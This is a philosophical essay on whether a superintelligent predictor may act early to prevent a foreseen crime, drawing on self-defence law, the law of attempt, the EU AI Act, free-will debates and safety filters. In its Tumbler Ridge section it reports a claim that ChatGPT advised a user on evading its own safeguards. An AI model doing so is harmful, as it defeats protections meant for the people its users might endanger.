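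In *Sahih Muslim*, a major collection of reports about Muhammad and his companions, a man asks Ibn Abbas, one of those companions, about killing children in war. Ibn Abbas tells him he must not do it unless he knows about them what Khidr knew about the boy. Read literally, this is New's position, since ignorance is the only obstacle. In practice, the answer forbade the killing, because nobody could claim to know that much.

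The Talmud contains a similar case. Deuteronomy orders the execution of a "stubborn and rebellious son". The rabbis took this to mean a son who steals from his parents to gorge on meat and wine. The Mishnah, the older layer of the Talmud, explains that the court judges him for how he will end up, and that it is better for him to die innocent than guilty. One rabbi predicts that he will use up his father's money and become a highway robber. But the rabbis attached so many conditions to the law that some of them said no such son had ever existed or ever would.

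Ishmael, Abraham's exiled son, gets the opposite judgment. In a rabbinic commentary on Genesis, he is dying of thirst in the desert, and the angels object to God's saving him because his descendants will one day let Israelites die of thirst. God judges Ishmael by what he is now. The Talmud draws the general rule that heaven judges a person only by his deeds up to the time of judgment.

God knows the future in both cases, so certainty cannot explain why the judgments differ. One traditional explanation is that the rebellious son has already taken a step toward his later crimes by stealing, whereas Ishmael has not. This explanation is close to Ferzan's condition. The theft justifies doing something about the son, but it hardly justifies killing him, because stealing meat is only a small step toward highway robbery.

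Khidr's case lacks even that, and it is hard to see why killing the boy was necessary when a being with such power could presumably have changed the boy's heart. Believers can answer that God may take a life He gave, or that the boy is better off. A superintelligence does not have God's authority over life, however much it knows.

### Imminence

The law of self-defence traditionally allows force only against an imminent attack. Under this rule, if Pruitt learns on day 8 that Doyle means to kill him on day 30, Pruitt can't shoot Doyle first.

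The usual explanation for requiring imminence is that an attack three weeks away may never happen, and that Pruitt has time to call the police. On this explanation, imminence is a proxy for certainty and for the lack of alternatives, so the rule would have no purpose if Pruitt knew that the attack would come and that nothing else could stop it.

Writers who argue that imminence doesn't matter in itself often imagine a kidnapper who tells his captive, "I will kill you in a week." The captive can escape only today, and only by using deadly force. Most people would let him use it. But the kidnapping is already an act of aggression, so the example equally supports a rule that allows deadly force only after such an act, however far off the killing is.

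In *Defending Imminence* (2004), Ferzan argued that imminence is more than a sign that force is necessary, because it marks the point at which someone has become an aggressor. Self-defence is a response to aggression, and a man who only holds a grudge has not yet attacked anybody. On her account, the imminence requirement would still apply even if prediction were perfect. It does not require waiting until the last second, however, and her later idea of preventive interference allows action once the person begins to carry out his plan, at least for measures milder than shooting him.

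### Preparation, attempt and abandonment

Criminal courts face a version of this question whenever the police interrupt a crime. For example, they must decide when preparing to kill someone becomes attempted murder. The Model Penal Code, a model statute from which many American states borrow, requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards killing. Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, lists some of the Code's examples of such steps, including lying in wait, following or searching for the intended victim, and possessing materials that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances.

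Doyle might reach that line on day 12, when he has looked up Pruitt's address and driven past it twice, if a prosecutor could prove what he intended. Buying the pistol on day 20 is less clear, since people buy pistols for lawful reasons. Some courts instead ask how much the person had left to do, and on that test Doyle would probably be safe from conviction until day 30. Others ask whether the person had gone so far that he would probably have finished if nobody had interrupted him.

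Greene argues that some convictions for attempt are already prepunishment, in a broad sense that includes punishment for crimes a person would have committed. He compares two stories about a man called John. In one, psychics report that John is about to murder his former wife, and agents arrest him for "future murder". In the other, his friends report it, and detectives follow him to her house and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches with a gun. If the court is really punishing the second John for what he would have done, Greene thinks the cases differ only in the source and quality of the evidence.

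Whether the court is doing that depends on why the law requires a substantial step. On the reading that suits Greene, the law accepts intent and a substantial step as standardised proof of what would have happened, because people who intend a crime and have started on it usually go through with it. On the other reading, intending to kill while taking the step is itself the crime, so what John would have done next is irrelevant.

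The law gives some support to both readings. The Code generally grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime, which makes more sense if the court is punishing the murder that would have followed. Prosecutors also never charge an attempt on top of the completed crime, though in most places they can add a conspiracy charge. But Greene accepts that practical considerations could also explain these facts, and he doesn't claim that one reading fits every case.

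If the step is required only as evidence, a certain forecast would make it unnecessary. A court with a perfect forecast could convict Doyle on day 1, before he had thought of shooting anyone. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that the step does more than prove a prediction. Larry Alexander and Ferzan take the opposite extreme in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). Greene reports that they would punish intentions or steps only if these risk harm in themselves. Driving past Pruitt's house would then deserve no punishment, but it could still be enough for the police to intervene. It seems right to separate the question of punishment from the question of police intervention, because the police need to act before a fair court would convict.

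The defence of abandonment is equally hard to classify. Under the Code, someone who has taken a substantial step goes free if he completely and voluntarily gives up his purpose. He must prove this, but only on the balance of probabilities. If the law punishes people for what they would have done, he goes free because he would not have committed the crime. A perfect forecaster would know on day 12 who was going to abandon their plans, and would not need to wait for them to do so. If the law instead punishes the step itself, the defence has to be a form of mercy, or an acknowledgement that someone who has already changed his mind does not need punishment to correct him. Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher of law, would let abandonment reduce the sentence but would still treat the attempt as a crime.

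The defence may also be meant to encourage people to turn back, since the state promises not to punish them if they do. Knowing that Doyle will ignore this promise doesn't make it useless to everyone else, and the state can't keep the promise if it arrests people as soon as they take a first step.

The Code could also undermine a system that warns people, because it does not count a change of mind as voluntary if unforeseen circumstances prompted it by making the crime harder to commit undetected. A call from a superintelligence that knows the whole plan is such a circumstance. If Doyle goes home on day 20 because of the call, he may save Pruitt and himself but still have no defence to a charge of attempted murder. Legislators who wanted warnings to work would have to change this rule, because otherwise Doyle could reasonably conclude that it was too late to turn back.

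### A ban on prediction alone

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

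On day 8 there are no such facts about Doyle. By day 20 there are the searches, the two drives and the pistol, and the police could argue that these are enough.

The ban makes no exception for accurate systems. The Act's preamble ties it to the presumption of innocence and to the principle that people should be judged by their actual behaviour, which suggests that lawmakers meant it to survive better technology. The ban also makes no exception for gentle responses. As written, it would stop the police from using a forecast based on Doyle's personality, whether to arrest him or to offer him debt advice. This is sensible while forecasts are poor and nobody can be sure what officers will do with them. If forecasts were perfect and whoever acted on them were benevolent, a ban on harsh measures would be easier to defend than a ban on the prediction itself.

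### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

AI companies have to decide when to tell the police what users write to their chatbots. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The company closed the account. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

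OpenAI's threshold for a report was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Two weeks after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, the company's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026). The company had since loosened its criteria, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, means or time, and it would now refer the account to the police. It had also found that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban.

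The old threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. A perfect forecast would settle how likely the harm was, but it would not make a distant harm imminent. In June 2025 the shooting was eight months away, so a company that knew for certain it was coming would still have found no imminent risk. Requiring imminence makes some sense before shooting an attacker, but not before telling someone about a certain massacre, unless the requirement is only a way to handle doubt about whether the harm will happen.

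Companies also seem to care about more than probability. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI did not automatically refer users who threatened to harm themselves to police, out of respect for their privacy. Such a threat can be as credible and imminent as a threat to harm someone else, but the person at risk is also the one whose privacy a report would invade.

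Families, survivors, the province and the local school district have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that two of the employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. In November 2026 the company asked a federal court in California to dismiss the cases. According to Infobae, it argues that the First Amendment protects the conversations, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also denies having the duty that California has placed on psychotherapists since the Tarasoff case. The court has not ruled, and most of the conversations remain sealed.

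A therapist knows one patient well, whereas an AI company sees messages from hundreds of millions of people. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, law professor Robert Diab points out that the police and mental-health workers already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar, including concerns about guns, while OpenAI had only the chats. This weakens the claim that a report would have prevented the shooting, though the police might still have learned something new from the chats.

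However, Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid its own safeguards, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI had a stronger duty to act than a stranger who overheard her, because its product had helped her.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes lower thresholds. He fears that users would face police investigations or worse over private conversations, and that similar rules would spread to email and stored documents. He would rather judge companies by whether they have sound, public procedures and follow them. The new criteria are hard to assess without knowing how many other people meet them. One killer, whose case prompted some of the scrutiny, would have met them, but this is weak evidence that they distinguish killers from other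 people. The Next Web (2026) adds that the change is voluntary, that OpenAI can reverse it at any time, and that Canada has no law requiring such reports.

Most of these objections concern error and surveillance, and certainty would eliminate the errors. With a perfect forecast, it would be indefensible to stay silent about eight deaths. But the forecast would require someone to read everybody's messages, which Geist could still object to. How much a report wrongs the user also depends on how the police respond, since the same phone call can lead to a visit from a trained officer or a raid by armed ones.

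### How much each means needs to justify it

The early measures available against Doyle differ so much that no single rule about certainty could cover them all.

| Means | What Doyle loses | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering mediation or debt advice | An afternoon, if he accepts | Ordinary concern for him |
| Asking him about Pruitt | Some privacy | A reasonable worry |
| Warning Pruitt | Some of his reputation | A serious danger to Pruitt |
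| Holding his pistol for a few weeks | The use of lawful property | Near certainty, and perhaps his intention |
| Detaining him for a month | His freedom, and probably his job | An act towards the killing, and no milder means |
| Killing him | Everything | An attack under way that nothing else can stop |

A friend doesn't need a forecast to offer Doyle mediation. Doyle can say no, and if he says yes, he has made the choice that Smilansky wanted to leave to him. Certainty is more than enough to justify the actions in the first three rows, but it is not enough for the last two, because by day 8 Doyle has done nothing to make himself liable.

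The hardest case is one in which only detention would work. Suppose the superintelligence knows on day 8 that Pruitt will die unless somebody locks Doyle up. If one night is enough, locking him up seems permissible. Even the innocent man beside the trolley track had to accept a bruise to save lives, and Doyle, who would be the killer, surely owes at least as much. A month is harder to justify, although governments sometimes quarantine innocent people for weeks. Ten years would be too much to demand of an innocent man.

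So certainty permits some early force. Before Doyle has acted, it permits roughly what we could demand of an innocent person who would otherwise cause a death. Once he has begun to carry out his plan, he has less reason to complain, and others may do more to stop him. The exact limit is open to dispute, but a better forecast won't change it.

### When force is necessary

Even someone fully liable to defensive force keeps some protection from it. Under the necessity condition, such force is justified only if no milder means would protect the victim as well. An officer who can stop Doyle by shouting is not justified in shooting him, even though Doyle is holding a pistol.

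If talking to Doyle on day 8 would work, locking him up that day is unnecessary. The same condition applies to later options, so early detention is also unnecessary if officers could stop him on day 30 just as reliably and with less harm than a month in a cell would do. Certainty that he will shoot doesn't change this, because the milder means would also save Pruitt.

The choice is harder when the milder means is less reliable. In the cost model, a month's detention totals 45 units, all of them burdens on Doyle. Waiting to seize him at the door totals 40, half of it his burden and half Pruitt's risk. Waiting is therefore slightly better if Doyle's burdens count in full. Many people would count them for less once he is liable, because he is creating the danger. If each unit of burden on Doyle counts as *d* units, detention totals 45*d* and waiting totals 20*d* + 20, so detention is better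 whenever *d* is below 0.8.

A small discount for guilt is enough to justify locking him up early, so it matters whether he has done anything to earn that discount. But the justification also depends on how often the officers fail. If they failed once in a thousand times instead of once in fifty, *d* would have to be below 0.04 to justify early detention. If they never failed, early detention would be unjustified however guilty he was, as long as his burdens counted at all. Whether any late means could be both that gentle and that reliable depends on speed.

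The necessity condition also restricts late force. An officer who first learns of the plot at 5.40 p.m. on day 30 may have to shoot, and does no wrong by shooting. A superintelligence that knew on day 8, made no call and then had the same officer fire the same shot would be in a different position, since milder means were unavailable only because it had not used them earlier.

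## People whose choices are not yet determined

If Doyle's choice is determined, a forecast that he is 99.9% likely to shoot Pruitt falls short of 100% because there is something the superintelligence has not found out. If his choice is undetermined, the superintelligence may know everything there is to know on day 8, and Doyle may still go home.

If someone draws a card face down from a pack of a thousand, only one of which has a red dot on its face, the probability that the card has the dot is 0.1%. But the card already has the dot or lacks it, and anyone can check by turning it over. If an atom has a 0.1% chance of decaying in the next hour, nobody can check in advance whether it will. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, two atoms can be exactly alike at the start of the hour even though only one of them will decay. Philosophers call the atom's kind of probability objective chance,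 because it doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule for reasoning about objective chance, which he named the Principal Principle:

Cr(*A* | Chₜ(*A*) = *x* and *E*) = *x*.

Chₜ(*A*) is the chance, at time *t*, that *A* will happen. *E* is any evidence about the world up to *t*, and Cr is how confident a reasonable person should be in *A*, given *E* and the fact that the chance is *x*. That confidence should be *x* whatever *E* contains. So if the chance of a shooting on day 8 really is 99.9%, no further fact about Doyle's past or his brain should make anyone's confidence higher or lower than that. Lewis made an exception for evidence that comes from the future, such as what a crystal ball might show.

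A track record can't show whether a forecast is uncertain because the system lacks information or because people's choices are not yet determined, since about one person in a thousand goes home in either case. If a better system later identifies who will go home, the old figure at least partly reflected ignorance. If no system has done so, the choices may be undetermined, or nobody may have thought of the right measurement yet.

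### A thousand people

Suppose a thousand people each have a 99.9% chance of going ahead with a murder, and their choices are undetermined and independent. On average, one of them would refrain. There is about a 37% chance that nobody would refrain, a 37% chance that exactly one person would, and a 26% chance that two or more would. Nothing about these people on day 8 indicates who would refrain, so the only way to find out is to wait.

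Now suppose that another thousand people's choices are all determined. Of these people, 999 will go ahead and one, Nora, will not, but the predictor wrongly predicts that she will. A better predictor could have identified her as the exception on day 8.

In the cost model, acting early carries the same expected extra wrong for both groups, 0.001 × 50 for each person, or 50 for the whole thousand. But if the superintelligence acts early with everyone, Nora can truthfully complain that she would have gone home and that it should have looked harder. Nobody in the undetermined group can complain that it should have looked harder, and it is doubtful whether any of them can say more than that they might have gone home.

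A thief who steals a thousand lottery tickets after the draw, but before the owners have checked their numbers, takes the prize from a particular person. If the thief instead steals them before the draw and the organisers then cancel it, each owner loses a small chance of winning, but nobody can say that any particular owner would have won.

The comparison assumes that there is no fact about what an undetermined person would have done if left alone. Philosophers have disputed this assumption for centuries. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, held that such facts exist and that God knows them. If he was right, the undetermined group may also include someone like Nora, though no amount of evidence would let a predictor identify her.

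If Molina was wrong, wronging someone through the predictor's mistake differs in kind from wronging someone by closing an open choice. Nora has one large complaint, while the others have a thousand tiny ones. Someone who cares most about the person with the strongest complaint will therefore find it easier to justify acting early against the others. That is odd for anyone who expected undetermined choices to deserve more protection. To avoid this result, one has to hold that taking away an open choice is a serious wrong in itself, however small the chance that the person would have used it well.

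### Whether only libertarians can insist on waiting

Smilansky's *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) argues that this kind of respect is available only to libertarians. Suppose determinism is true and people can predict one another completely. A man will commit a crime in a week. Compatibilists hold that he will commit it freely and be to blame for it. Waiting in case he changes his mind is pointless, because everyone knows he won't. So compatibilists have no principled objection to punishing him today. Libertarians do have one, because they can say he may still refrain, even at the last moment. Smilansky concludes that determinism makes a large moral difference, although compatibilists typically claim it makes none.

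Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, replied that the trouble comes from predictability. Suppose people have libertarian free will, and the police have a time machine. They travel forward, watch Smith commit a crime and return. His choice is undetermined, but they know how he will make it, so they have no more reason to wait than the compatibilist has. The time machine is far-fetched, but as Beebee says, so is perfect prediction in a deterministic world with any chaotic systems.

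Lake developed the point without a time machine by distinguishing two readings of Smilansky. Smilansky might mean that waiting is pointless because Algy, the driver who is going to speed, *will not* change his mind. Libertarians then have the same problem whenever somebody knows the truth about Algy's future. They could face it even if every free choice is undetermined, because on the "block" theory of time future events are as real as past ones. Or Smilansky might mean that under determinism Algy *cannot* change his mind. But many compatibilists say that he can, in the sense that he would if he wanted to, and Smilansky would have to refute them first. Lake concluded that on either reading, compatibilists and libertarians can both insist on waiting or neither can.

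Wisniewski (2009), in *Free Will and Preactions*, objects to Beebee that if choices are undetermined, there is no future yet for the police to visit. That objection depends on a disputed view of time. In any case, a superintelligence has no time machine and must predict from evidence about the present. By Lewis's rule, its forecast could in principle approach 100% under determinism, but for an undetermined choice it can't rise above the chance that the choice will be made. Beebee and Lake are right that determinism and foreknowledge can exist without each other. But they mostly go together for a predictor that works from evidence, so a libertarian will usually have some chance of a different choice to wait for, even if it is only one in a thousand.

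Stephen Kearns defended compatibilism by pointing out that the punishment might cause the crime. Smilansky (2008), in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*, quotes Kearns's conclusion that prepunishment is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody". Smilansky answered by limiting his claim to people who already fully intend the crime and will commit it whether or not anyone punishes them first. Tomlin, in *Retributivism and Prepunishment*, similarly suggests that an official would need excellent foreknowledge of what would happen both with the punishment and without it.

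Michael Robinson argued in 2010 that compatibilists have ordinary principles that rule out prepunishment. Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, a student conference paper, sets them out in two pairs:

- Punishing someone for a crime is justified only if he deserves it, and he deserves it only if he committed the crime.
- Punishing someone for a crime treats him as having committed it, and it is appropriate to treat a thing as having some feature only if it has that feature.

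Robinson gives the example of Jones, who will sell his house in a year and then refuse to move out. Even if this is already determined, the future buyer can't throw him out as a trespasser today, because Jones still owns the house.

Shatsky's objection to the second pair is that we may treat a friend as someone who is going to die while she is still alive. This seems to help Robinson, since treating her that way is very different from burying her. The first pair is weaker, because New, who defends punishing Algy early, thinks people can deserve punishment for what they haven't yet done. Vanessa Lam's *On Smilansky's Defense of Prepunishment* (2016) sides with Smilansky, arguing that in a compatibilist's world offenders will actually carry out their intended crimes and are rightly held responsible, so morality doesn't require us to wait. But Jones's trespass is just as determined, and the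 buyer still has to wait. A compatibilist can therefore hold that what someone may do to Jones today depends on his position today.

Other compatibilist objections rely on the purpose of punishment. Lake suggests that a punishment should make sense to the person who receives it, which is hard if he knows nothing of the crime he is going to commit. Bill Wringe's *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism* appeals to the idea that punishment communicates something to the offender, which is compatible with determinism. A related worry is that nobody can feel remorse for what he hasn't done. Kaiserman is unconvinced. He imagines that Algy comes to see in jail that speeding is wrong, but knows he will do it again one day when he is running late, and he thinks Algy can sincerely regret that now.

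The dispute protects Doyle less than it protects Algy. A phone call from Doyle's sister doesn't treat him as a murderer or express blame, so it breaks none of Robinson's principles and needs no theory of punishment. Only the concern about leaving a choice open also applies to prevention, because if the call on day 8 succeeds, Doyle never chooses at the door.

### What Doyle can do and what a predictor can know

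Kaiserman thinks philosophers have given determinism too much attention here, because "can" has several meanings. He follows Lewis, who said that something can happen if it is consistent with certain facts, and that which facts count depends on the conversation. A pianist on a train can play Chopin if we consider only her training, but she can't if we also consider that there is no piano. Similarly, if determinism is true, Doyle can't turn back at the door given the laws of nature and the state of every cell in his brain, but he can given only that he is awake, sane and able to walk. Kaiserman says this second, less detailed kind of ability may be what matters morally, and that no one has shown otherwise.

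Smilansky now makes a similar point in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (2025), where he writes that a determined person can do otherwise in one sense of the word but not in another. He assumes that libertarian free will doesn't exist and argues that compatibilists and their opponents are each partly right. Someone choosing lunch has all the freedom he could reasonably want if he would have ordered the spaghetti had he preferred it. But for a man who loses the best years of his life in prison, it also matters that forces beyond his control made him the person who chose as he did.

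The libertarian will reply that only the detailed sense counts, and the existence of other senses doesn't refute him. But the disagreement should then be about whether respect for Doyle requires leaving open what is possible given everything about him, or only what he is able to do.

Kaiserman's other answer, which underlies his example of the habitual speeder, is that remote possibilities of error don't prevent knowledge. Knowledge depends on whether the person could easily have been wrong. A driver looking at a real barn knows that it is a barn if there are no painted barn fronts nearby, even though he couldn't tell the two apart. He doesn't know this if the countryside is full of painted fronts, because he could easily have been looking at one of those instead.

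This works for the habitual speeder, but it is harder to apply to the thousand people. If the superintelligence knows that each of them will go ahead, it can conclude that all thousand will, although the chance of that is only 37%. Lotteries raise the same puzzle. A person with one ticket in a thousand has a 99.9% chance of losing, but most people would say that she doesn't know she will lose until the draw. Similarly, one of the thousand people could easily turn back, since on average one does. The superintelligence should therefore claim to know only each person's chance of going ahead, not what each person will do.

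Some philosophers go further and say that if a choice is open, there is not yet any fact about how the person will choose. Kaiserman sets this view aside because, if it is correct, nobody can be prepunished. Ben can't punish Algy for speeding tomorrow if it isn't yet true that Algy will speed. Prevention doesn't require such a fact. A town can put a barrier on a dangerous bend even if it isn't yet true that any particular driver will go over the edge. Pruitt faces a 99.9% chance of being shot whether or not it is already true that Doyle will shoot him, and the superintelligence would be trying to reduce that chance.

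### Which choices are open

Libertarians need to answer the objection that undetermined choices are a matter of luck. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined God rewinding the world to just before an undetermined choice and letting it run again a thousand times. If Doyle had a 99.9% chance of shooting, he would shoot in about 999 of the replays and go home in about one. Since everything before the choice is the same each time, his going home looks like luck. If it is, it is hard to see why anyone should respect his choice.

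Kane's answer begins with people who are torn, such as a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. She is trying to do each, and which one she does is undetermined. Kane says that either way, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons, so the choice is hers and not an accident. Choices like this form her character, and much of what she does later follows from it.

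That reply makes some undetermined choices worth protecting, but it doesn't fit well with the case of a man who is 99.9% likely to commit murder. He hardly seems torn. His act probably flows from a character that he settled long ago, and the remaining 0.1% may come from a stray disturbance in his brain that has little to do with his reasons. *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* reports a related point that New made against Smilansky. If Algy has declared that he is going to speed, New argues, we respect him by taking him at his word, and betting that he won't do it means betting that his will is weak. Doyle thinks this goes too far, because a man who turns back from murder at the last moment may be losing his nerve, but he may also have finally started to see clearly.

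On Kane's view, Doyle's last open choice might also come well before he reaches the door. Suppose that on day 25 he sits outside his sister's house for an hour, trying to decide whether to go in and tell her everything. He drives away, and from then on his character and circumstances determine that he will shoot. By day 26 he has no open choices left, so a libertarian who follows Kane has no more reason than a compatibilist to wait until Doyle reaches the door. The libertarian's reason for waiting on day 8 was to let Doyle make the choice he faced outside his sister's house. A superintelligence would need to know when a choice had closed, and it is unclear what evidence would show this, since Doyle might still be able to change his mind after the forecast has risen to 99.9%.

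### A sign that comes before the choice

An intervener who wanted to respect open choices might try to wait, and step in only when Doyle was about to decide to shoot. Harry Frankfurt's best-known argument, from 1969, uses such an intervener for a different purpose.

In a common version, a neuroscientist named Black wants Jones to kill someone and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to decide against killing, he will blush first, and the device will then make him decide to kill. Jones doesn't blush. He decides on his own to kill, so the device is never triggered. Jones seems fully responsible, although he couldn't have decided otherwise. This is why Frankfurt concluded that responsibility doesn't require an alternative.

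Kane and David Widerker raised a dilemma about the blush. If it is perfectly reliable, so that its absence guarantees that Jones will decide to kill, then something before the decision seems to have determined it, and a libertarian will deny that Jones decided freely. If it is unreliable, Jones might not blush and still decide against killing, so he had an alternative. Defenders of Frankfurt have since built cases without a prior sign like the blush. Alfred Mele and David Robb, for instance, described a second process in the brain that would produce the same decision at the same instant if the person's own thinking did not. Philosophers still dispute whether two such processes could run side by side in the way the case requires.

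The superintelligence has the opposite aim from Black, but it faces the same dilemma. Suppose Doyle's pulse jumps one second before he decides to shoot. If the jump guarantees the decision, his choice has already closed by then, and stopping him takes away no open choice. If 1% of the people whose pulses jump go home anyway, the superintelligence takes an open choice away from everyone it stops, and about one in a hundred of them might have turned back. A better sensor wouldn't help, because there is nothing more to detect before an undetermined choice. The God Machine has the same problem if it acts before the decision.

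If Doyle's choice remains open until he makes it, an intervener can leave it entirely to him only by waiting until he has chosen. The intervener then has only the second between his decision and his shot to stop him, and an officer with human reflexes can do very little in that time.

### What compatibilists could be waiting for

A compatibilist needs reasons to wait that hold even when Doyle's choice is determined. Some are practical, such as the chance that the forecast is wrong or that a milder method will become available. These reasons disappear if prediction is perfect and the methods are slow.

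Wisniewski argues that compatibilists then have no limit on how early someone could intervene. If waiting is pointless once Doyle has formed his intention, because the result is already determined, it was equally pointless before he formed it, since the causes run back through his childhood to the beginning of the universe. An intervener could send him to a therapist as a boy, or even prevent his mother from having him. Wisniewski takes this as a reason to reject compatibilism.

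However, the argument shows only that determinism doesn't pick out a moment to act, not that every moment is equally good. Preventing the man's birth is a far greater intrusion than asking his sister to call, and a compatibilist can object to it for the same reasons as anyone else. The compatibilist can also point out that on day 8 the man has a plan that someone could talk to him about, whereas as a boy he had never heard of Pruitt.

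Smilansky's 2025 paper doesn't discuss prepunishment, but it suggests a better reason to wait. According to the paper, respecting agency includes giving people "real space in the world" in which to exercise it. Parents lend a seventeen-year-old the car because he has become able to weigh reasons and answer for what he does, and that reason would hold even if his driving were determined. By the same reasoning, Doyle's deliberation at the door is his own. If he were one of the people who turn back, he would do so by deliberating, and intervening early would prevent that deliberation.

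This gives compatibilists a reason to leave most decisions alone, including many bad ones. That reason seems weak when everyone knows the deliberation will end in a shooting. Smilansky wrote in 2008 that a compatibilist's respect for persons should not depend on the pointless. The early measure may also itself be a conversation, in which Doyle can deliberate three weeks sooner and without a gun in his hand. If what matters is that he exercises his judgement, he may do so better in a talk with his sister on day 8 than on the doorstep.

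### The victims and the smallest chance worth waiting for

Much of the harm from respecting an open choice falls on other people. With the invented figures from Doyle's case, officers fail 2% of the time if they wait until the door. If they wait for all thousand people, about twenty of the intended victims will die and about 980 people will go through a violent arrest, so that on average one person can turn back unaided. Talking to everyone early, if it works, puts a burden of 2 on each of the thousand.

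Waiting would be as good as acting early only if wronging the one person who would have refrained were about 38 times as bad as a death. Few libertarians would say that. A libertarian could say instead that early action wrongs all thousand people by closing their choices, but the wrong to each would then have to be about 38 units, nearly twice the burden of a violent arrest. If any open choice mattered that much regardless of the odds, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the person would refrain would justify waiting as well as a one-in-three chance. In an undetermined world, almost every act may have some such chance of not happening. More plausibly, an open choice matters to the extent that the person might choose otherwise.

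Pruitt's claim to protection also doesn't depend on whether the 0.1% reflects ignorance or chance. Either way, he could fairly ask why he should run a 2% risk of death to preserve an option that his attacker will almost certainly not use. But his claim doesn't always win. If a thousand people each had a 99.9% chance of refraining, one of them would kill on average, and again nobody could identify that person beforehand. Acting early against everyone would wrong, on average, 999 people who would have refrained, and waiting is much the better choice under the model.

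How small a chance of refraining can be and still justify waiting therefore depends on what waiting costs. Let *q* be that chance, and let *L* be the total loss from late action when it is needed, including the risk that it fails. In the cost model, acting early and waiting then have the same expected loss when

*q* = (*L* − 2) / (*L* + 50).

| Loss from late action (*L*) | Smallest chance of refraining that justifies waiting |
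|---|---|
| 40, as for the officers at Pruitt's door | 42% |
| 20, the same arrest if it never failed | 26% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 2.05 | 0.1% |

With human officers, then, a libertarian who accepts these figures should wait only if Doyle is seriously undecided. Even if we ignore Pruitt's risk, the arrest is so much worse for Doyle than the talk that waiting is justified only if the chance of Doyle turning back exceeds one in four. A one-in-a-thousand chance would justify waiting only if late action were almost as mild as a conversation and almost never failed. If late action were no worse than the conversation, any real chance that Doyle would turn back would justify waiting.

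## What speed adds: acting late with gentle means

With human officers, waiting until Doyle has decided means a violent arrest and a 2% chance that Pruitt dies. Both result largely from how slowly people notice things and move. A fast enough superintelligence might avoid them.

### The last usable moment

How long an intervener can wait follows from a simple rule:

last usable moment = time of the harm − lead time of the means − reaction time of the intervener.

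Reaction time hardly matters for mediation, which takes weeks, but it matters a lot at the door. Suppose Doyle fires 1.8 seconds after his final decision. An officer standing nearby needs half a second to realise what is happening and another second and a half to grab Doyle's arm, so he has to start 0.2 seconds before Doyle decides. A device in the pistol that detects within a millisecond that the trigger is moving, and blocks the firing pin 50 milliseconds later, could wait until about a twentieth of a second before the shot.

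Automatic emergency braking follows the same rule. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). A driver who takes a second to react covers another 14 metres first, so he has to notice a child in the road from 26 metres away. A system that reacts in a tenth of a second can wait until the child is 13.5 metres away, and many drivers will have braked before then. But reacting faster doesn't shorten the braking distance. Comfortable braking, at 2 m/s², takes 48 metres, so a system that waits until the last moment has to brake hard.

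Engineers use the same idea in safety filters, which are programs that check a controller's commands and change them only when necessary. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) allows a command if the machine could still reach a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, which many robots do by slowing down. Otherwise the filter overrides the command, so it doesn't intervene until the machine is at the edge of the states from which safety can still be guaranteed.

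Intervening only at that edge can make corrections abrupt. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a filter of this kind that avoids every obstacle but makes the controls jump between their extremes near the edge. Real filters also tend to intervene too soon. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the safe region that engineers can calculate explicitly may be much smaller than the true one. Better calculations can help with both problems. When *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) compared filters, the one that identified more states as safe also made milder corrections.

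A safety filter only has to calculate what the driver could do next and whether there would still be time to prevent a crash. It doesn't have to predict what he will do. For Doyle, this means speed can partly replace prediction. Anyone holding a loaded pistol in front of another person could fire within half a second. Officers who need two seconds to intervene could guarantee safety only by seizing everyone in that position, including people who would never shoot. The device in the pistol can leave all of them alone until a trigger moves.

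### How late a person can still stop

A machine this fast might be able to wait until Doyle himself could no longer turn back. Experiments can help establish when that point comes.

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), ten people each played a game against a computer, using a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point by pressing the button while the light was green and lost one by pressing it after the light had turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from that stage to train a program to detect the readiness potential, a slow electrical signal that starts more than a second before a spontaneous movement. In the next two stages, the program turned the light red whenever it detected the signal.

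Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, gives the results in detail:

| Outcome | Random red lights | Program predicting | Program predicting, players told |
|---|---|---|---|
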